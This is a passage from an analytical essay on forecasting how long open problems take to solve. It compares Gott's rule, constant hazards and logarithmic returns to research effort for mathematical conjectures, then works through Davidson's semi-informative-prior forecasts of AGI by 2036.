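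Gott tested his rule on 44 Broadway plays that were running on the day his paper appeared. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals, and that the intervals were right for 94% of 313 world leaders. But such wide intervals are easy to satisfy. Ord also shows that, for anything with a beginning and an end, guessing that it will last as long again as it already has is too low half the time and too high the other half, provided one repeats the guess throughout its life. This holds even for people, because guesses much too low for children offset guesses much too high for the old. This balance doesn't make the rule sensible at any particular age. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, points out that under the rule a woman on her 50th birthday has a one in three chance of living past 150.

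### Whether a problem's age matters

Bergal's constant hazard and Gott's rule both use only dates, yet they give different forecasts for old problems. Lipton and Regan described this conflict in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, where the two methods diverge at a problem age of about 87 years if the hazard is 1%.

The 87-year figure depends on the comparison and inputs chosen. Lipton and Regan compared the chances of lasting another third of the present age. If they had compared the chances of lasting as long again, the methods would have diverged at 69 years. With Bergal's 0.6%, their own comparison gives about 146 years. The methods still disagree, though, because they take different things as known.

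Caves gives the example of an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. Someone who finds it still excited after 15 minutes should give it a 5% chance of lasting another hour, because an atom doesn't age. Gott's rule gives 20% instead. In reply to an earlier critic, Gott conceded that his method doesn't apply when the decay rate is known.

If the rate is unknown, age becomes evidence about it. Ord works through the case where a hazard is constant but could be anything between zero and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaged over all these values, the chance of lasting t years is

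S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

Once Kt is large, the chance that a problem is still unsolved at age t is very nearly 1/(Kt), so each doubling of the age halves that chance. The expected hazard is then about 1/t, the same as under Gott's rule. The observer's estimate falls because each year without a solution makes high hazards less plausible, not because the problem has become harder.

The same arithmetic applies to a list that mixes easy and hard conjectures. Suppose half have a hazard of 2% a year and half have 0.2%, so the average starts at 1.1%. After a century, 14% of the easier conjectures are still open, compared with 82% of the harder ones. The average hazard among the open conjectures is then 0.46%, and after two centuries it is 0.25%.

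An open conjecture usually falls between the atom and Ord's case. We can estimate from the list how quickly mathematicians solve conjectures on average, but not the hazard of this particular one. A simple compromise is to start with an expected hazard of 1/170 and let it fall to 1/(170 + T) after T years without a solution, which is similar to a method Davidson uses for AI. The chance of a solution in the next ten years is then 10/(180 + T).

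| Age of conjecture (years) | Constant 0.6% hazard | Gott's rule | Uncertain hazard, 0.6% on average at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 91% | 6% |
| 50 | 6% | 17% | 4% |
| 170 | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| 300 | 6% | 3% | 2% |

The compromise may assume too much variation between conjectures. It implies that a third should still be open after 350 years, compared with 13% under Bergal's exponential. The close fit suggests that hazards differ less from one conjecture to another and that the forecast should be nearer the constant column, though few conjectures are old enough to test this. For conjectures less than a century old, the choice between these two columns makes little difference. Gott's rule is a poor choice for any listed conjecture, because the list already provides a typical waiting time. As Caves argues, the rule suits only someone who can identify no time scale for what they are forecasting.

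### If the field doubles or halves

None of these rules has a term for the amount of research. With Bergal's hazard, an open conjecture has a 6% chance of being resolved in the next ten years whether the number of mathematicians doubles, halves or falls to zero. Sevilla and Erdil made their forecast the same whether one counts in days or years, but it still changes if one counts in researcher-years, because a growing field adds more of them each year. Lipton and Regan mention a similar adjustment to the Doomsday argument, in which one counts human births instead of years.

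A defender of calendar time can reply that Bergal's 0.6% hazard comes from centuries in which mathematics was growing, so it already reflects any effect of that growth on waiting times. Applying it to the future assumes that the field will keep growing, and the work will keep getting harder, at about the same rates as before. That was a fair assumption for mathematics in 2020, and a forecaster without a reliable count of researchers could hardly have done much better.

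The reply works only if growth and difficulty cancelled each other out. If growth was raising the hazard, the average over the whole record is already too low for the present, as in the example where the hazard doubled in 1950 and the method gave 0.87% instead of 1%. The reply also doesn't help Gott's rule or Laplace's, because nobody fitted them to a growing field. Both give the same result for 70 years of AI research whether most of the work took place in the 1960s or in the past five years. A forecaster who expects growth to speed up or slow down, as Whitfill and colleagues do for computing power, has to adjust the calendar figure, and the dates don't show by how much.

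## The view that steady waiting times reveal logarithmic returns

In a growing field, forecasts based on dates alone stay accurate only if problems get harder about as fast as the effort on them grows. In a footnote to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) observes that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. From this he concludes that returns to mathematical effort are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. If he is right, a forecaster who knows how fast a field is growing can use its steady waiting times to work out how success depends on effort, and then apply the result to a field that grows faster or slower.

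The footnote supports a larger argument about which problems deserve money. Kwa defines a problem's tractability as the share of it that one can expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10% as typical. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks that few solvable problems are this hard. He guessed that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven. A problem ten times more tractable than usual would almost certainly be solved after one doubling, and such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems should therefore lie within a hundredfold range.

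One commenter asked whether this assumes its conclusion. The reply was that it assumes tractability doesn't change much with the amount already spent, which implies the conclusion. The case for that assumption consists of the conjectures and some earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

In a series of posts in 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns from ignorance about how hard a problem is. He imagines a problem that researchers solve completely once their total effort reaches some threshold, its difficulty, and not at all before. For problems such as designing an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. As a test for this kind of ignorance, he suggests that no range from X to 10X should seem more than 30% likely to contain the difficulty.

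On a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten has the same width, such beliefs form a low, broad hump. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat box. If the box runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose a conjecture could need anything between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance that the amount needed falls in each of the four factors of ten in that range. Each doubling of effort then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it goes from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 400,000 to 800,000. If mathematicians have already put in 10,000 researcher-years without success, only the range from 10,000 to 1,000,000 remains, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success.

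Someone who knew nothing about a problem's scale would need a different distribution. Their beliefs shouldn't depend on whether they count effort in hours or years, and only a power law keeps its shape when the unit changes. Once researchers have put in effort E₀ without success, the result is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the difficulty exceeds E is (E₀/E)^α. A smaller α makes very high difficulty more likely. Cotton-Barratt credits this proposal to Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013), which applied it to calendar time to predict when researchers would know how much further progress artificial general intelligence required.

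Under the box distribution, each doubling of effort solves the same share of the original problems, whereas under a Pareto distribution it solves the same share of those still open, which is closer to Kwa's constant percentage. The difference is small at first but grows over time. If problems start with a hazard of 0.6% a year and effort grows exponentially, the box distribution implies that all of them will be solved after about 170 years. The exponential curve that Bergal fitted to conjectures leaves 37% open at that age.

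*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) supports the theory with data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research and experience curves, which show how production costs fall as total output grows. According to Scannell, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. If yearly approvals stayed level while spending grew exponentially, each doubling of cumulative spending produced the same number of drugs, as logarithmic returns predict. But stricter testing requirements could raise the cost of each drug without making discoveries harder. The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals per dollar then rose slightly, though each new drug had fewer eligible patients.

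These examples concern whole fields, for which Cotton-Barratt has a separate argument. Suppose a field's problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many needing around 1,000 units of effort as around 100, and the harder ones are no more valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the problems near 1,000 take ten times as much work as those near 100 and yield the same benefit. Returns are then logarithmic in practice as well as in expectation.

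Researchers may not know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considers a field that divides its effort equally among all the open ones. In his example there are 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. The field has solved 16 after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the rate of success falls by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the 2 expected under logarithmic returns, because fewer problems remain and each gets more attention. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that effort would really concentrate in this way, since the number of questions in a field usually grows as people work on it.

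Mathematics as a whole doesn't have logarithmic returns. Exponentially growing effort on a fixed stock of problems with logarithmic returns would produce a steady number of proofs per year. The yearly number has instead grown, largely because mathematicians keep posing new conjectures. Kwa's inference is better understood as a claim about the conjectures posed at any one time.

### From doublings of effort to years

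If a field's yearly input has long grown as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, its cumulative effort is the current yearly input divided by g, as Cotton-Barratt points out. At 2% growth, all past work equals 50 years of work at the current yearly input. Because g is constant, cumulative effort also grows as e^(gt).

Let E₀ be the cumulative effort when someone poses a problem. After t years it is E₀e^(gt), and if difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, the share of such problems still open is

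S(t) = (E₀ / E₀e^(gt))^α = e^(−αgt)

This is exactly the survival curve for a constant hazard, h = αg. Each 1% increase in cumulative effort solves about α% of the open problems, and in an exponentially growing field, cumulative effort grows by the same percentage every year.

The derivation assumes that work mathematicians did before anyone posed the problem counts toward solving it. One reason to count this work is that proofs of new conjectures often rely on old theory. Without this assumption, the hazard needn't be constant from the start.

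Now suppose instead that each researcher-year has the same chance of solving the problem, however many researchers have already failed. The hazard is then proportional to yearly input, so it rises as e^(gt). If it starts at h₀, the share still open is

S(t) = e^(−(h₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

This is a Gompertz curve, which demographers use because adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age. If the hazard starts at 1% and effort grows by 2%, the two assumptions soon give very different results.

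| Years since posing | Yearly effort compared with the start | Still open, Pareto with α = 0.5 | Still open, fixed chance per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 times | 71% | 61% |
| 69 | 4 times | 50% | 22% |
| 104 | 8 times | 35% | 3% |
| 139 | 16 times | 25% | 0.06% |

The exponent α is the hazard divided by the growth rate, and both are uncertain. Hisano and Sornette's hazard of 1% and growth of 2% give α = 0.5. If effort grew at 4%, as the number of mathematical authors did, the same hazard gives α = 0.25. Bergal's hazard of about 0.6% lowers it further.

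| Hazard | Growth in effort | α | Share of open problems solved per doubling of effort | Share solved per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.25 | 16% | 44% |
| 0.6% | 2% | 0.3 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.6% | 4% | 0.15 | 10% | 29% |

Only the last row matches Kwa's typical figure of 10% per doubling. It is also the only row that meets Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, under which no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing the true value. With α = 0.5, about two thirds of open conjectures would be resolved before effort increased tenfold, so anyone who knew this could estimate a typical conjecture's difficulty fairly well. The evidence from conjectures and the argument from ignorance therefore support each other only if the hazard is near the low end of the estimates and growth is near the high end.

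One can also apply Laplace's rule to effort instead of years. After E researcher-years without success, the chance that another x researcher-years will also fail is E/(E + x). In a field growing at rate g, total effort after t more years is Ee^(gt), so the chance of no success by then is e^(−gt). This is the Pareto case with α = 1, where the hazard equals the growth rate. Davidson uses a related rule for artificial general intelligence, counting percentage increases in research input as trials. The rule looks too optimistic for conjectures, because it implies a hazard of 2% to 4% a year, compared with estimates of 0.6% to 1%.

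The hazard depends heavily on whether the Pareto distribution describes effort or time. Fallenstein and Mennen apply it to time, so the hazard is α/t and falls as the wait gets longer. If it is applied to effort, the hazard is constant only while effort grows exponentially. If the number of mathematicians levelled off, each year would add a smaller percentage to cumulative effort. With α = 0.5, a hazard of 1% would then fall to 0.5% after 50 years. If each researcher-year instead had a fixed chance of success, the hazard would stay at 1%.

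### How much effort each conjecture gets

These calculations assume that effort on each conjecture grows as fast as the profession. If the number of conjectures grows as fast as the number of mathematicians, each conjecture gets the same amount of effort every year, and a fixed chance of resolving it per researcher-year is enough to explain a constant hazard. Under logarithmic returns, the hazard should instead fall as the conjecture ages, because each year's effort adds a smaller percentage to the cumulative total. A constant hazard would then be evidence against logarithmic returns, if it were informative at all.

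Hisano and Sornette make this assumption in their model, so their constant hazard can't support Kwa's inference without a different account of where conjectures come from.

The growth rates don't settle whether returns are logarithmic either. If mathematicians increased by 4% a year and conjectures by 2%, effort per conjecture grew by about 2%. A hazard of 1% then gives α = 0.5 again, not 0.25. If the number of mathematicians grew only as fast as world population, about 1.25% a year, each conjecture got less attention over time.

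Dividing mathematicians by conjectures may be the wrong calculation, though. A new theory can help with many conjectures at once, including some that its inventors never considered. If most useful work is like this, every conjecture benefits from the whole profession's work, however many others are open, and Kwa's inference is stronger. Presumably some work is shared and some helps only one conjecture, but I know of no measurement of the proportions, and they can't be calculated from a list of dates.

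Mathematicians have spread their attention unevenly across the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. The supply of these problems is fixed, while the profession grows. Thomas Bloom's online index listed 1,105 of them at the end of October 2025, including 685 open ones. But Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Bloom writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the problems vary hugely in difficulty and in how much effort people had already put into them. Some were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. For the others, a problem's age is a poor guide to how much people have worked on it.

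### A flat curve can hide a rising hazard

Kwa's premise is that the percentage of open conjectures proved each year has stayed roughly constant through history. As the example of a hazard that doubled in 1950 showed, a nearly exponential survival curve doesn't establish this, because it groups conjectures by age rather than date.

A Kaplan–Meier estimate can hide a steady rise in the hazard just as well. Suppose that each researcher-year has a fixed chance of success, that effort on every conjecture grows by 2% a year, and that mathematicians pose 2% more conjectures each year. The hazard then doubles every 35 years. If it has now reached 2%, the estimate for the whole list would show a hazard of 1% for new conjectures and about 0.86% for those a century old, which is only about half the present hazard.

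The Gompertz curve in the table above describes conjectures posed in the same year, and would show up clearly if there were enough of them. But a list of about 150 conjectures posed over several centuries is too small to divide by year. A better test would divide the number of proofs in each period by the number of conjectures then open, and compare this rate between periods. In the data of Hisano and Sornette, solutions accumulated faster than conjectures. At face value this suggests a rising hazard and better than logarithmic returns, though their record may be too short to tell.

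### Easy problems fall first

Even if the hazard was constant while effort on each conjecture grew, returns on any particular conjecture needn't have diminished. The conjectures may instead differ in difficulty. Mathematicians solve the easy ones early, so the average open conjecture becomes harder even though no individual one does.

Demographers have worked out the mathematics for human deaths. Each person's risk of dying rises with age, but frail people tend to die first, so the average risk among survivors rises more slowly and may level off. *The Oddity of Heterogeneity* gives a formula for this, in which a person's frailty multiplies a Gompertz hazard and frailty follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. Applied to research problems, with ease of solution in place of frailty, the average hazard among open problems is

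h(t) = h₀e^(gt) / (1 + (γh₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

where γ measures how much the problems differ in ease.

If they are all alike, γ is zero and the hazard keeps rising. Otherwise the hazard eventually settles at g/γ. With an initial hazard of 1%, growth g of 2% and γ = 2, the formula in *The Oddity of Heterogeneity* gives a hazard of exactly 1% at every age.

This is the Pareto curve with α = 0.5, since α = 1/γ. After 69 years, effort on each problem has quadrupled, and so has each problem's own hazard. But the problems still open are on average a quarter as easy as those at the start, so the average hazard across open problems hasn't changed.

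The levelling off doesn't depend on the gamma distribution. According to *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, the frailty of survivors approaches a gamma distribution from many different starting points. A hazard that is constant from the beginning is more of a coincidence, because h₀ must equal g/γ. With γ = 1 the hazard in the example would climb from 1% to 2%, and with γ = 4 it would fall to 0.5%. Researchers are unlikely to detect such differences in data on conjectures. *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration* notes that they don't always detect the slowdown even in human deaths, where the records are vastly larger.

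AI systems demonstrate this more cleanly, because an experimenter can count their attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by the Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should if each attempt has a fixed chance of success. Averaged across all the problems, this chance fell much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems had extremely low chances of success.

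They also proved that if the density of problems with a very small chance p of success per attempt is proportional to p^(b−1), the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse holds too. The exponent b plays the same role as α. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) obtains the same kind of power law by assuming that the chances of failure follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Repeated attempts by an unchanging model are much simpler than mathematical research, where people learn from failure. But the experiment shows that diminishing returns across a list of problems are compatible with a fixed chance of success per attempt on each problem.

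### Whether mathematicians work in parallel

In 2012 the writer Gwern drew a different lesson from Hisano and Sornette's paper. He thought the constant hazard and the link to population together suggested that work on conjectures is more parallel than serial. Groups working in parallel can make progress at the same time, and the wait depends mainly on how much effort a problem gets. Extra people help much less when the work is serial, because each step must wait for the previous one.

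The evidence for this is thin. The paper links population to the number of conjectures posed, not to how quickly mathematicians solve them. That link would be consistent with Gwern's reading if effort per conjecture stayed constant, but so would a fully serial process whose steps take the same time in every century.

Gwern and Kwa could both be right. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk studied software that searches for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. With twice as many machines, it finds the same bugs in half the time, so the work can be done in parallel. But finding each additional bug in the same time can require doubling the number of machines, even if they never interfere with one another, because the remaining bugs are so much harder to find.

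The two readings lead to more different forecasts after a jump in effort. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year and the number of mathematicians working on each conjecture suddenly doubles. If the chance of success per researcher-year is fixed and effort is otherwise constant, the hazard rises to 2% and stays there. If difficulty follows a Pareto distribution and effort grows 2% a year before and after the jump, the hazard also rises to 2% at first, but it falls to 1.3% after 35 years and eventually returns to 1%. The two forecasts are almost the same for the first few years.

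### When returns aren't logarithmic

One commenter on Kwa's post called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption to drop once you know something about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't have delivered a vaccine to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar exception for problems with a known minimum cost, and for those with a slow but certain solution, where success becomes very likely once spending covers the cost of that solution.

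Kwa lists other exceptions. Clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden has roughly linear returns, since each extra worker removes about as much as the last. Teleportation may be impossible, and even if it isn't, nobody knows where to start. Another commenter argued that a problem may be neglected because people have spent almost nothing on it. The commenter had looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to give to.

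Commenters also disagreed about a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One thought the student probably had more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, because they might find a trick. Another thought that a student who couldn't get hints or learn new material might already have tried everything they knew. Similarly, there is reason to expect progress from the next doubling of research effort if researchers keep developing new methods, but there may not be if they only repeat old attempts.

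More recent discussion is about when research can beat logarithmic returns. Suppose researchers generate ideas at random and can always recognise the best one. If the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in their number improves the best idea by the same amount. If quality follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the last. But if quality has a heavy tail, so that a few ideas are far better than the rest, the best idea can improve much faster. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, a hundred times as many ideas make the best one about ten times as good.

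If the quality of ideas is exponentially distributed, each equal step in quality requires the same multiple of effort, so a field that grows exponentially reaches milestones placed at those steps at roughly regular intervals. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the intervals get shorter even if the field grows no faster. Recognising the best idea must also take few resources, which may be true when a computer can check a proof but often isn't when the only test is an expensive experiment.

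## The view that forecasts should count effort instead of years

If returns to research are logarithmic, a forecaster should count doublings of effort, and years matter only because effort doubles more times as the field grows. Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy is the fullest attempt to forecast AI this way. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much AI research had been done and whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He then asked what chance that person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

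His estimate was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. These numbers are now out of date, and even in 2021 he deliberately calculated them without considering what AI systems could do. The method is still worth studying because, unlike the calendar rules, it makes a forecast depend on research input.

### The four inputs

With one trial per year, Laplace's rule of succession would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson kept the rule's structure but made four of its assumptions adjustable. The trial definition is the amount of research that counts as one trial, such as a year's worth. The start date is when trials begin to count. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the estimated chance of success per trial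 falls as failures accumulate.

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson took each trial to be a year and looked for comparable achievements.

| Comparison | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious goals that a serious scientific field pursued | At least 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
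| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He thought the scientific goals were the most relevant. He listed 11 that researchers had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. The conservative figure allows for failed efforts, which the list leaves out. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all of the supporting arguments fairly weak.

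Virtual successes are imaginary ones added to the record, as in Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1/(X + n/v)

Suppose the chance starts at 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, it falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson found far too large a change, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. He mostly used one. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/X gives exactly a 50% chance of success within the first X − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore much the same as guessing that AGI would take 300 years, with even odds of it taking more or less.

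His main start date is 1956, but he also tried 5000 BC, arguing that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%. But far fewer people were alive in ancient times. If each year counts in proportion to world population, the seven millennia before 1956 contain only as many trials as 168 modern years, and the chance is 2.9%. Even the calendar version of his forecast therefore needs some measure of effort when it covers a long enough period.

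### The calculation in calendar years

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails after n failures is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). The fractions for the next N trials cancel as they did for Laplace's rule, so the chance that all of them fail is (X + n − 1)/(X + n + N − 1). Ignoring the ones, which hardly matter for large X, the chance of at least one success is

N/(X + n + N)

For AGI, the estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, this gives a 16/380, or 4.2%, chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

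The 64 years of failure have little effect on this result. Without them the chance would be 16/316, or 5.1%. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI by 2036 a very low chance had to believe it was extremely hard from the outset, because the failures alone couldn't justify such a low number.

### Why percentages of effort

The most obvious way to include the size of the field is to treat each researcher-year as a trial. The formula then implies that by the time total effort reaches E researcher-years, the chance of success is about E/(X + E). This is 25% when E is a third of X and 75% when E is three times X, so the middle half of the probability spans a ninefold range of effort. A field growing at 11% a year crosses that range in about 20 years.

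Davidson rejected this definition because he didn't think anyone knew the difficulty of AGI so precisely. It also fails Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, because the tenfold range centred on X has a 52% chance of containing the true difficulty, above his limit of 30%. And once total effort is far above X, the definition still gives a field growing at 11% about a 10% chance of success in the next year, even after a thousand years of failure.

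He considered three definitions based on researcher-years.

| What counts as a trial | Number of trials per year if the field grows exponentially | Davidson's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Grows exponentially | Unreasonable |
| A 1% increase in research within a single calendar year | Grows by the same amount each year | Plausible results, but little theoretical basis |
| A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | Constant | Preferred |

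The preferred definition also follows from a standard economic model of research, if each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

When a field has long grown at 11% a year, its total effort to date grows as fast as its yearly effort. The total therefore goes through about eleven 1% increases every year, whether the field has a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand. A calendar year is then a good unit of effort, but not if the growth rate changes or the forecaster compares fields that grow at different rates.

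Measuring effort in percentage increases may go too far in the other direction, however. With Davidson's central inputs, the middle half of the probability spans a factor of about 10^15 in total effort. No field could grow that much, because it would run out of people. In one of his calculations, the number of AI researchers grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Each 1% increase in total effort then takes longer than the last, and there is a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. Davidson was content with such a long tail, but it leaves little probability for any one doubling of effort, about 5% for the first doubling after 1956 and 3% for the first after 2020. By comparison, the previous section's estimates for mathematical conjectures ranged from 10% to 29%.

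### Adjusting for the growth of AI research

The first-trial probability of 1/300 applies to a year, so Davidson had to convert it to a probability for a 1% increase in effort. He assumed that the fields in his comparisons typically grew 4.3% a year, and he chose the new probability so that a field growing at that rate would have the same forecast whether trials were years or 1% increases in effort. His central estimate was that AI research was growing 11% a year, so each calendar year of it counted as about 2.6 typical years (11/4.3).

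The 64 years of failure become 164 typical years, and the 16 years to come become 41. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

41/(300 + 164 + 41) = 8.1%

Davidson's own calculation gives 7.9%. Growth at 2.6 times the typical rate roughly doubles the forecast, rather than multiplying it by 2.6, because faster growth also increases the number of past failures. If AI research had grown at ten times the typical rate since 1956, the chance would be only 14.5%, and no constant growth rate could raise it above 20%.

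A change in growth after 2020 has a clearer effect because it leaves the past unchanged. The table applies his central inputs to three possible futures.

| Yearly growth in AI researchers after 2020 | Typical years of research from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 4.8% |
| 11% | 41 | 8.1% |
| 22% | 66 | 12.5% |

The calendar version gives 4.2% in every row. If the number of researchers had stopped growing in 2020, the effort-based forecast would still have been slightly higher than that, because the field was already so large that 16 more years of work would have nearly tripled its total effort. Doubling the growth rate doesn't immediately double the number of trials because, as Davidson explains in a footnote, the growth rate of total effort takes years to catch up with that of the workforce.

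### Where the difficulty comes from

This calculation uses only a waiting time taken from other fields and the ratio of two growth rates. It does not use the number of researcher-years spent on AI or the number that any earlier technology needed. The total for AI by 2020 could have been ten thousand or ten million, and the forecast would still be 8%. Davidson counts effort to adjust the calendar forecast, but he never measures difficulty.

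The adjustment depends on the typical growth rate. The 4.3% figure is the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States across all fields from 1930 to 2014, not the growth in the fields that produced the 11 achievements Davidson considers. He acknowledges that a few large fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could produce the same total, in which case a typical field would grow faster than 4.3%. If he doubles the typical rate to 8.6%, the forecast falls from 7.9% to 5.1%, and most of the adjustment disappears.

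The growth rate for AI is also uncertain. The 11% comes from a count of peer-reviewed papers over two decades, because none of his sources directly measured growth in the number of researchers. Estimates from other sources, including conference attendance, ranged from 3% to 21%. Growth of 3% gives a forecast of 3.2%, and growth of 21% gives a forecast of 11%.

A forecast based on how long mathematical conjectures stayed open depends heavily on how fast research effort on them grew in that time. Counting calendar years, their hazard of 1/170 a year gives a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting effort instead raises this to 11% if effort on the conjectures grew at 4% a year, and to 14% if it grew at 2%. All three estimates use the same record of dates, and nobody knows which growth rate is right.

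Davidson suggested that future research could set the first-trial probability more directly, by finding out how many researcher-years past achievements took. Without that information, the argument still supports the claim that if AGI is about as hard as the goals in the comparison, and AI research grows faster than the fields that achieved them, AGI should take fewer years than those goals did.

### Counting computing power

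In Davidson's last definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Davidson would have preferred to define trials by the total computing power used in AI research, but that was harder to measure and forecast.

He again needed a first-trial probability, and in his simplest method he took one from the researcher-year version. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. At 11% growth a year, total research effort doubled about once in the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

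The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost about $4.6 million. He assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that the largest run would then cost $100 million on a cautious estimate or $100 billion on an aggressive one.

He combined this method with three others that take their idea of difficulty from biology.

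| Assumption about the computing power AGI needs | Chance by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five doublings are worth one doubling of research | 7% | 13% |
| Even odds of success by 10^24 operations, roughly what a brain performs in 30 years | 9% | 16% |
| Even odds by 10^41 operations, an estimate for all of animal evolution, and no chance below 10^21 | 13% | 22% |
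| An 80% chance that the amount lies between 10^21 and 10^41, spread evenly across the factors of ten | 15% | 29% |

Averaging all of these gives Davidson's estimate of 15%.

The last row is the easiest to check. The range from 10^21 to 10^41 spans twenty factors of ten, each of which starts with a 4% chance of containing the amount of computing power AGI needs. GPT-3 covered about 2.7 of them without reaching AGI, which raises the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5%. A training run costing $100 million in 2036 would use about 2,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3, or 3.3 more factors of ten, which gives a 15% chance of reaching AGI (3.3 × 4.5%).

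The 15% reflects both the switch from counting researchers to counting computing power and the last two methods' assumption that success was impossible below 10^21 operations. Under that assumption, almost none of the failures since 1956 lower those methods' forecasts. Only the first row uses the same idea of difficulty as the researcher-year forecast, and its average is about 10%, not much above the 8% from counting researchers.

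### Combining the forecasts

In his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave 30% of the weight to each of the three inputs (calendar time, researcher-years and computing power) and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any rule that had implied a high chance of AGI by 2020, since nobody had built it by then.

For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, 64 years of failure change their weights to 39% and 61%, because the chance of that many failures is 61% under the first and 94% under the second. This reweighting can also turn an optimistic starting point into a pessimistic forecast. If Laplace's original rule starts with 80% of the weight and impossibility with 20%, the years of failure raise the weight on impossibility above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. Replacing Laplace's first-trial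 probability of 50% with 1/100 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 6%.

### Reviews and objections

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) reviewed forecasts of transformative AI for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's team rated Davidson's highest among the forecasts that took the outside view, which means relying on similar past cases instead of details of how AI works.

Three academic reviews accompanied the original report. In one, *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Hanson (2020) complained about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions instead of stating them at the start. The complaint applies to the typical growth rate of 4.3%, which isn't one of the four named inputs but determines how far the researcher-year forecast differs from the calendar one.

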